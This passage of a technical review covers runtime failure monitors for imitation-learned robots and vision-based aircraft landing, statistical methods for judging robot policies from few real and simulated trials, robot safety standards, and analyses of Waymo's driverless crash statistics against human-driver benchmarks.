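Agia and colleagues use a slow model only where a delay does little harm. They monitor robots that learned a task by imitating people. Each robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, and then plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one. A robot that is working properly may plan to go around an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it shouldn't keep switching between the two.

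The first part of their monitor, Sentinel, measures this consistency. The planner is random, so two plans may differ by chance. To account for this, the monitor draws many plans at each step and compares the distributions from successive steps over the movements that overlap. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold from successful runs, for example at the level that 95% of those runs stay below.

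A robot can also fail while its actions stay consistent, by stalling or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To detect these failures, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, checks whether the robot is making progress, using video of the run, a description of the task and the time left. On simulated failures mostly of this kind, the consistency check alone detected 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points.

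On a real robot pushing a chair, the combined monitor detected all ten failed runs and gave one false alarm in ten successful ones. As with the Tesla that passed ten cases at Mcity, ten out of ten is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. The alarm came after 9.6 seconds on average. Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them, so it could stop a robot from continuing to push a chair against a wall, but it is not designed to stop a collision in time.

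The choice of calibration data also determines which error the engineers can limit. Luo and colleagues calibrated on failures, which let them limit missed alarms. Agia and colleagues used successes, which are much easier to collect. Their guarantee therefore covers only false alarms from the consistency check, and they acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of detecting failures.

*Foresight* (2026) presents a monitor that uses a world model to predict the consequences of the robot's actions, and checks the model's internal representation for signs of failure. It doesn't need access to the policy's internals, but the world model takes a lot of computation and may be too slow for agile tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on monitors that read the policy's internal representation, and studies whether deliberately altered examples make them more reliable when conditions change. Both use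 conformal prediction to set their thresholds, and the guarantee for *Foresight* again requires that calibration and deployment conditions match.

### A consistency check for landing aircraft

A monitor can depend less on past data if it has a physical fact to check against. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a study by Stanford and an Airbus subsidiary, uses the known shape of the runway for this check.

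Valentin and colleagues' network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. For each coordinate, it predicts a position and a standard deviation, which indicates the likely size of the error. Training penalises large errors, especially when the predicted standard deviation is small, and also penalises standard deviations that are larger than necessary. On 1,261 validation images, three versions of the network were off by 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on average. The predicted standard deviations were slightly too small in the version they examined more closely, and they suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

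These uncertainties are reliable only for images like those in training. On an unfamiliar image, the network may make a large error but report low uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues therefore add receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, a check from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the measured distances are consistent with one position. If they aren't, at least one distance must be wrong.

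For the runway, the four corners supply eight numbers, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The program finds the position and orientation that fit the corners best, and computes where the corners should then appear. With $r_i$ for the remaining mismatch in each coordinate and $\sigma_i$ for its stated uncertainty, the test statistic is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

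If the network's errors follow the stated bell curves, $T$ has a chi-squared distribution with $8 - 6 = 2$ degrees of freedom, so the chance that it exceeds a value $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 6 would give a false alarm in about 5% of images, or more than one every second at 30 images per second. A threshold of 27.6 lowers the rate to one image in a million, or about one false alarm in nine hours of continuous use.

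The network sometimes places the far end of the runway much too close. To test the check, Valentin and colleagues simulated this mistake by shifting the far end by 184 metres in every validation image. The resulting values of $T$ were clearly separate from the normal ones, but the error was very large, so the result doesn't show how small an error the check can detect.

The check also fails when the errors are consistent with each other. If the network places all four corners ten pixels too far left, the result is almost the same as the picture from an aircraft pointing in a slightly different direction, so $T$ stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. An independent measurement would help, such as a satellite position to compare with the camera's estimate.

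### False alarms and unsafe stops

Luo and colleagues suggest that an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience, which is reasonable if a driver can ignore it but not if the car brakes by itself. Suppose a monitor assesses the traffic every 20 seconds and gives a false alarm 1% of the time, which is worse than Luo's rate on nuScenes. It would give 1.8 false alarms per hour. If dangerous situations arise once every 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 95% of them, only about one alarm in 1,900 is real. A car that made an emergency stop at every alarm would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

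Even a justified stop can be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a junction or outside a fire station may block an ambulance, as robotaxis have sometimes done. Sinha and colleagues count a stopped aircraft as safe, but another aircraft may be about to land on the same runway. Their method also has no way to resume normal operation after an alarm, so the aircraft would stay on the runway until someone moved it.

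A recovery set still seems the right approach, provided that engineers account for other people when they define it. For a motorway, the set could include the hard shoulder and exclude the traffic lanes. The planner would then have to keep a route to the shoulder available, much as the drone kept a landing place within reach. In a tunnel without a shoulder, the best fallback may be to continue slowly to the exit, which requires enough working sensors to stay in lane.

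A graded response also makes false alarms less disruptive. On a first, doubtful alarm, the car can slow down, which is easy to reverse and gives it more time. It can pull over if the alarm persists, and brake hard only if a collision is close. At 8 metres per second, with the same delay and braking as before, the crosswalk car needs 9.8 metres to stop instead of 18.6.

These measures help little if many cars raise the alarm for the same reason. If a power cut switches off a city's traffic lights, each car may have a good reason to stop, but together they could block the streets. An average false alarm rate calculated for individual cars does not measure this risk. Engineers would have to simulate the whole fleet and add a limit on blocked roads to its requirements.

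## Judging a learned robot from few trials

Researchers often have only a few dozen trials of a robot arm on each task, because someone has to put the objects back after every trial. The arm may also fold towels one week and clear a kitchen counter the next, whereas a self-driving car does much the same task for millions of miles, and a company can pool the records of its whole fleet.

Many of these robots learn by behaviour cloning. A person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to imitate the movements. The trained network, or policy, turns camera images and joint positions into commands. Training a policy this way doesn't require a simulator, so there may be no accurate one to test it in. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute note in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) that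 researchers commonly judge such policies on fewer than 50 trials.

### What 20 trials can show

Suppose a robot folds a towel correctly in 18 of 20 trials. The observed success rate is 90%, but a worse robot could have been lucky. The exact 95% lower bound is the success rate $p$ at which 18 or more successes would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{20-k} = 0.05$$

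The solution is 0.717, so the trials support a success rate of only about 72%.

Supporting a claim of a 99% success rate takes 299 trials without a failure, by the same calculation as for the 300 crossings. With one failure it takes 473 trials, and with two, 628. At three minutes per trial, 299 trials last 15 hours, and they cover only one policy doing one task in one room. The robot also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. With a true success rate of 99.9%, it has a 74% chance of completing all 299 trials without a failure.

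Current practice falls well short of this. The Toyota Research Institute runs 50 hardware trials and 200 simulated trials per task and policy, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Even 50 successes in 50 trials would only support a claim that the success rate is at least 94%. The simulated benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) uses ten trials per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials for comparing policies on a single task.

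A small number of trials can be enough to show that a robot meets a required success rate. Vincent and colleagues tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They then added other objects. When none of these was red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of 64% on its success rate. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the robot in the first setting but not the second.

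Both bounds apply only to the conditions of the trials, and it is hard to guess which changes to those conditions will matter. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects in five tasks. Changing a can to green or a square to tan badly reduced the success rate, while changing a cube to blue made little difference.

Their bound is slightly tighter than the ordinary one because it adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. For 18 successes in 20 trials, the bound could fall anywhere between 72% and 78%. Two laboratories with identical results could report different bounds, and a careless laboratory could redraw the random number until the bound was high enough, so the ordinary bound seems a better choice for a safety claim.

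### Stopping when the result looks good

These bounds assume that the engineers fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a policy succeeds exactly half the time, and a team wants to claim that it succeeds more often. If the team computes the exact bound once, after 20 trials, it will make this false claim 2% of the time. If it checks after every trial and stops as soon as the bound exceeds 50%, it has many more chances to make the claim by luck. Five successes in the first five trials are enough, and so are seven in the first eight. By the twentieth trial, the chance of a false claim has risen to about 10%. A team that kept testing indefinitely would be certain to make the claim eventually. Running a few more trials after a disappointing result also raises the chance of a false claim.

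A sequential test allows for all these looks. The version in Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compares a new policy with an old one and keeps a running total of the evidence, $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_1$ for the new policy and $r_0$ for the old one, both between 0 and 1, the total becomes

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)$$

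The number $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, is like the share of her money a gambler bets. The evaluator may change $\xi$ between trials but must choose it before seeing the next result. The test stops in favour of the new policy when $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

If the new policy is no better than the old one, each factor averages at most 1. The total then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a game that doesn't favour her. She has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so the chance of a false claim is also at most one in 20, however often the evaluator checks the results. With $\xi = 0.5$, the total grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight wins for the new policy without a loss bring the total to 25.6 and end the test. With one loss,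 the new policy needs ten wins.

The 5% is the chance of announcing an improvement when there is none. It is not the chance that an announced improvement is false, although the theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* is worded that way. If a laboratory tries 100 new policies and only ten are really better, it may announce those ten along with four or five false improvements, so about a third of its announcements would be wrong.

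### How many trials the tests save

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test for trials that end in either success or failure. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and a program calculates beforehand which results would justify stopping at each point. The researchers applied STEP to hardware trials they had already run in full.

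| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late in training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

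Large differences between policies show up after few trials. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator would have to allow up to 500 trials per policy for the last two rows, if the true rates there equal the observed ones. Published improvements of eight or nine percentage points from a few dozen trials therefore deserve little trust.

Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials further. *Beyond Binary Success* reanalysed five hardware tasks for which the Toyota Research Institute had planned a total of 500 trials. When each trial was scored only as a success or failure, STEP would have needed 376. When trials earned points for each completed step, the paper's new test needed 286, or 43% fewer than planned. An older sequential method needed only 260 on the same scores, so the saving here came from the scoring and not from the new test. Progress scores can also rank policies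 differently from success rates. A policy that always completes seven of eight steps scores higher than one that finishes the task in half its runs and does nothing in the others, although the first never finishes the task.

Ranking seven policies means comparing 21 pairs, and each comparison adds a chance of error. The usual correction divides the permitted error equally among the pairs, which makes each test very strict. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead passes each decided pair's share on to the undecided pairs, and needed up to half as many hardware trials. In one comparison of four policies, the method behind a public leaderboard put one policy first, but AnyRank, using all the available data, ranked that policy below another at 90% confidence. AnyRank can also leave policies tied, which is often all the data can support.

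### Combining real and simulated trials

Where a simulator exists, engineers can run it thousands of times and use a few real trials to correct its errors. They repeat each of $n$ real trials in simulation from the same starting position, then run $k$ further simulations. If $F_i$ is a real result, $G_i$ its simulated partner and $G'_j$ the result of an additional simulation, the estimate of real performance is

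$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta\,G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta\,G'_j$$

Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which uses a few real measurements to correct a large set of machine predictions.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 28 of 40 real trials (70%) and in 32 of the 40 matching simulations (80%), while 1,000 further simulations give 75%. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is $0.70 - 0.80 + 0.75$, or 65%. The simulator found the 40 starting positions easier than average by five points, so the formula lowers the real result by five points. It doesn't matter that the simulator is too optimistic, because its average error appears in both sums and cancels. This requires the starting positions in both sets to come from the same distribution, and $\beta$ must not depend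 on the results. (Choosing it from the same trials adds a small bias.)

The simulations help only if they predict individual trials well enough. If the simulator and the robot disagree in only four of the 40 pairs, the standard error is 4.9 points, compared with 7.2 for the real trials alone, and the 40 pairs give the same precision as about 86 real trials. If they disagree in 16 pairs, about as many as chance would produce, the standard error rises to 10 points and the simulations make the estimate less precise. With $\beta = 1$, simulation helps only if the differences $F - G$ vary less than the real results do, by enough to offset the error in the second sum.

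A better choice of $\beta$ avoids the harm by giving a poor simulator little weight. With the best value, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Even with unlimited simulations, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by only a quarter, while 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford co-authored by Pavone, used this formula on cars and a walking robot. For the car, it estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. With 781 extra simulations, 138 paired drives gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone. The correlation was 0.995, probably because the simulator rebuilt the recorded scenes and ran the same driving software that had produced the recordings. As with log replay, the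 match may be worse for software that drives differently.

The four-legged robot was harder to evaluate. Luo and colleagues measured how well it kept to a commanded speed in 200 real trials, but the correlation with simulation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed. They then used 50 of the paired trials to train a program that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired trials would match 200 real ones. The 50 training trials bring the total to 195, so the method saves only five trials unless the engineers can reuse the program.

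Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) found savings between these extremes on a robot arm, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their first policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. They made five real attempts with each of 60 objects, matched them in simulation, and added 700 simulated objects. The correlation was 0.72, and the method saved about a quarter of the real trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved about a fifth. When they dropped the most difficult starting position, both the correlation and the savings fell to about zero.

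These savings are smaller than those for the car, partly because the correlation was lower and partly because Badithela and colleagues used confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials. They point out that the control variate method estimates its own variance from a few pairs. If that estimate is too low, the interval will be too narrow, and in their tests the method's intervals became less reliable as they added simulations. Their own guarantee assumes that the simulated and real objects come from the same distribution, which was not strictly true because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection.

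### Task success and safety

A success rate is a poor measure of harm. Dropping a sponge and spilling hot tea on someone both count as failures, while a robot that swings a knife past a person's face can still complete its task and count as a success. At 100 tasks a day, a 1% failure rate means about one failure a day, which may be acceptable for dropped sponges but not for spilled tea. Engineers therefore have to record contact forces, distances to people and dropped objects as separate results. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, dangerous outcomes.

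Robot safety standards mostly don't cover whether a robot succeeds at its task. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It requires companies to assess hazards and check protective functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. The checks include inspections, measurements and practical tests. If a robot works beside people without a fence, engineers measure how hard it presses or strikes and compare the result with a limit for each part of the body. The limit for a steady force on the chest is 140 newtons in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that ISO has since merged into the main standard. ISO 13482 covers robots that help people in daily life, such as household assistants.

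The electronics behind a protective function often have to meet "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Trials could not show this, so engineers calculate it from the components' failure rates and how the circuit detects faults. This approach works well with a learned policy because a tested limiter can cap speed and force regardless of what the policy commands, as in a runtime assurance architecture. But a force limit meant for a blunt gripper gives little protection if the gripper is holding a knife.

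Legged and humanoid robots also need a different kind of emergency stop. An industrial arm can cut its power and lock its brakes, but a balancing robot that loses power falls over. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit someone standing 1.5 metres away when it falls, even if its policy has never failed a task. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Until it is finished, engineers have to design many of the safety tests themselves. They would need to push the robot, make it slip and stop it in mid-step, then measure where it lands and how hard.

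## What miles on the road can show

Robotaxis gather experience much faster than robot arms do, because every ordinary trip counts as a trial. Whether they can gather it fast enough is an old dispute. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show at 95% confidence that its rate is no worse, a driverless fleet would have to drive

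$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence before release.

The arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. Waymo's safety data hub gives the total at the end of June 2026 as 271.3 million,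 an increase of roughly 100 million miles in six months. The total has almost reached the 2016 figure, but Waymo accumulated these miles while carrying the public, not before release.

### Waymo's own count

US regulators require companies to report crashes of automated cars. Waymo compares its reported crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers in the same counties. It leaves out freeway driving for both groups and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which something hit a moving or waiting Waymo car, regardless of fault, but not crashes in which the Waymo car was parked in a proper space.

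The table covers all driverless miles through June 2026. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with the human rate taken as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
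| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo car (four cities) | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92–98% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Any serious objection has to concern the comparison itself, above all the column of expected crashes.

San Francisco strongly affects that column. It accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, because Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 73%. In Los Angeles alone, the reduction is 65%.

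The reduction also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. Waymo cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has less control over whether the driver behind hits it than over whether it runs a red light.

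### Can the data separate the death rates yet?

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. A rough calculation shows how close it is.

The national death rate is hard to compare with a company's record because it counts deaths, while a company counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, but two vehicles were involved. The federal estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. In Waymo's cities and their surroundings, excluding freeways, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have about six involvements over Waymo's mileage.

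Waymo has had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, unless a police report is still missing, so at most three have been fatal. At least one was fatal, in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

| Fatal crashes in the record | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
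| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 15% |

If Waymo's vehicles have had one fatal crash, their fatal crash rate already differs from that of human drivers at the usual 5% significance level, but not if they have had two or three. If the number is three, the fleet would need about 350 million miles without another fatal crash to show a difference, which it could reach in late 2026 at its present pace.

This calculation probably makes Waymo look better than it should. Almost half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Crashes on slow streets are less likely to be fatal, so people driving Waymo's routes might have had fewer than six fatal crashes. If they would have had three, a count as low as one for Waymo would not be unusual.

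Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurate the reconstructions are, and they can't reveal fatal mistakes that people would never make.

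### The insurance institute's count

Companies reported even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people often don't report a dented door. This difference affects every such comparison. To account for it, Teoh and two colleagues read the descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Their judgement seems sensible, since the reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

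Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06 per million, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. There were no deaths, but human drivers would also have had a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary for the public, reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere between about 4% and 58%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had just two crashes there.

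The institute's data also don't show whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists more or less often than human drivers do. Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's hub, which covers many more miles, lists 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

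Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes, which explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap is presumably because Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's approach seems the better match, but it makes the headline figure depend heavily on a model of where crashes happen.

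A harsh test combines the figures least favourable to Waymo from each study. Waymo's rate, taken from its hub, is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 55% lower than the institute's human rate of 1.49, which has no correction for unreported crashes and no extra weight for busy streets. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only police-recorded injuries in human drivers' crashes. The two figures also come from different years. The result suggests that a different benchmark would change the size of Waymo's advantage but probably not eliminate it.

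### Objections to the comparison

The correction for unreported crashes uses a federal estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo concedes that this share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would be 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74%. The counts of serious injuries and airbag deployments are not corrected this way, which probably makes Waymo look less safe relative to human drivers than it is.

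Waymo was less careful in a September 2026 post, where it wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming that each prevented crash would have hurt at least one person. But 841 is an estimate, not a minimum, because it is the difference between an estimated benchmark and a count. Without the correction, it would be 513.

Empty cars make injury rates harder to compare, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports on automated cars with a national sample of human crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with a driverless car carrying passengers, and 66% of those with human drivers. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent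 difference in severity.

Jang's percentages suggest that if all of Waymo's cars had carried passengers, they would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would be 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would lower it to 59%. This adjustment is rough, because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags fired fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that its cars crash less often. Empty cars also benefit the public by putting fewer people at risk, as long as they don't add much traffic.

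Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places but not at the same times of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This may bias the comparison against Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and Waymo's researchers found that crash rates are generally higher late at night. The cities have little snow, and neither benchmark covers freeways. Critics cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. That limits the claim to Waymo's operational design domain but doesn't make the comparison within it unfair.

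Both studies count crashes regardless of blame, since a company that judged its own fault would have an interest in the answer. The institute made its own judgement that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and perhaps in another five. Insurance claims also partly reflect blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which found that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers.

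Counting only the crashes a car is to blame for would miss any rear-end crashes it provokes by braking sharply. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same weakness. In the institute's data, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, but the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. So there is no sign that Waymo's braking leads to more rear-end crashes, though the evidence is weaker than for its other crashes. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

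Waymo's total combines every software version since 2020. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too little for each version, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown so fast. Both points are true, but the average could mask a bad new release for a while. If human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a release must drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. The fleet drives that far in about four weeks. For fatal crashes, the release would need about 136 million miles without one, which would take eight months, and Waymo will probably have replaced it by then.

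Changes in the reporting rules also affect the crash count. Since June 2025, companies don't have to report a crash that injures nobody and causes $1,000 or less in damage, unless their car struck something or no other vehicle was involved. No data on human drivers follow this rule, so Waymo (2025) said in its release notes that it would stop comparing minor crashes. Companies must still report injury and airbag crashes, so the change shouldn't affect the table.

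Waymo built the benchmark it is compared against, but journals have reviewed the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The institute built a separate benchmark and reached a similar conclusion. But it used Waymo's mileage figures, because there was no other source. If Waymo overstated its miles, both studies would understate its crash rate. Nothing suggests that it did, but Teoh and colleagues sensibly want regulators to require standard mileage reports from every company.

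### A better driver than the average one

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, and people in old cars. It is the right benchmark for whether Waymo reduces harm compared with today's traffic, but a low standard for how well a machine should drive.

Newer cars are a stricter benchmark because many of them brake automatically. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's reductions in insurance claims are only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter benchmark still, but their crash rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

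Waymo therefore uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, and compares the model's response with that of Waymo's software in the same conflict. In June 2026, researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a model of human collision avoidance in Nature Communications. Such models simulate when a driver reacts to a threat and how she brakes or steers. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, engineers can use a model to estimate whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time, which helps them judge whether a crash was avoidable.

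This adds a standard for individual situations, which a crash rate can't provide, and engineers can apply it before anyone gets hurt. Mileage is still needed. An attentive driver may avoid a conflict by slowing down early, and a test that begins once the danger has appeared doesn't measure that. The result also depends on whether the model reacts as people do in rare emergencies, for which there is little data.

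### Counting prior evidence

The 275-million-mile figure does not account for what engineers already know about a car before it starts driving, from simulations, test-track results and the record of earlier versions. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with the driving record. But it normally requires a prior, which is a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, and nobody can justify every detail of one.

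Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Suppose an assessor can defend only one statement, that the rate of fatal failures is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$. She wants to claim that it is at most $p$, a larger number. Many priors agree with her statement, and the method uses the one that gives her claim the least support. This prior puts all the belief in a good car at exactly $\varepsilon$, where a clean record is least likely. It puts the remaining belief just above $p$, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After $n$ miles without a fatal failure, her confidence in the claim is at least

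$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}}$$

The human rate $p$ is 1.09 per 100 million miles, and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car's rate is at most $\varepsilon$ needs 76 million clean miles to become 95% confident that it is at most $p$. If she starts out only 50% sure, she needs 300 million, which is more than the method without a prior requires. Weak prior evidence therefore doesn't reduce the miles needed here, and strong prior evidence needs its own justification.

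After one fatal failure, the least favourable prior can assign all of the assessor's belief that the car is good to a failure rate of exactly zero. The failure rules out that rate, which leaves only the belief that the car is bad. To avoid this, the assessor also has to justify a smallest plausible failure rate.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study how missing detail in operating records affects safety assessments. Their example is a runtime monitor that either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor gives two false alarms and misses two real dangers. A less detailed log would record all four as failures without separating the two types, although a missed danger is usually much worse than a needless stop.

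Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who treats the coarse log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They recommend including the uncertainty about the failure types in the calculation, and collecting better logs where the effect is large.

Better logs are hard to produce. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The basic model also doesn't account for the similarity between the monitor's successive decisions. Salako and Muhammad cite related work that applies evidence from before a software change to the car after it, assuming the change didn't make the car worse. For a fleet with frequent updates, the value of this approach would depend largely on whether engineers can justify that assumption.

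### Companies that publish no mileage

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for such studies, according to IIHS. The institute found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Their crash rate would have been about the human average if they had driven 10 million miles, and twice that if they had driven 5 million. Crash reports alone can't establish the rate for Cruise, Zoox or the smaller fleets. Waymo's good record isn't evidence that the other fleets are safe, because they use different software.

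Researchers can still study what kinds of crashes these cars have. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But one type's share can fall because other types became more common, so a smaller share doesn't show that a fleet is safe.

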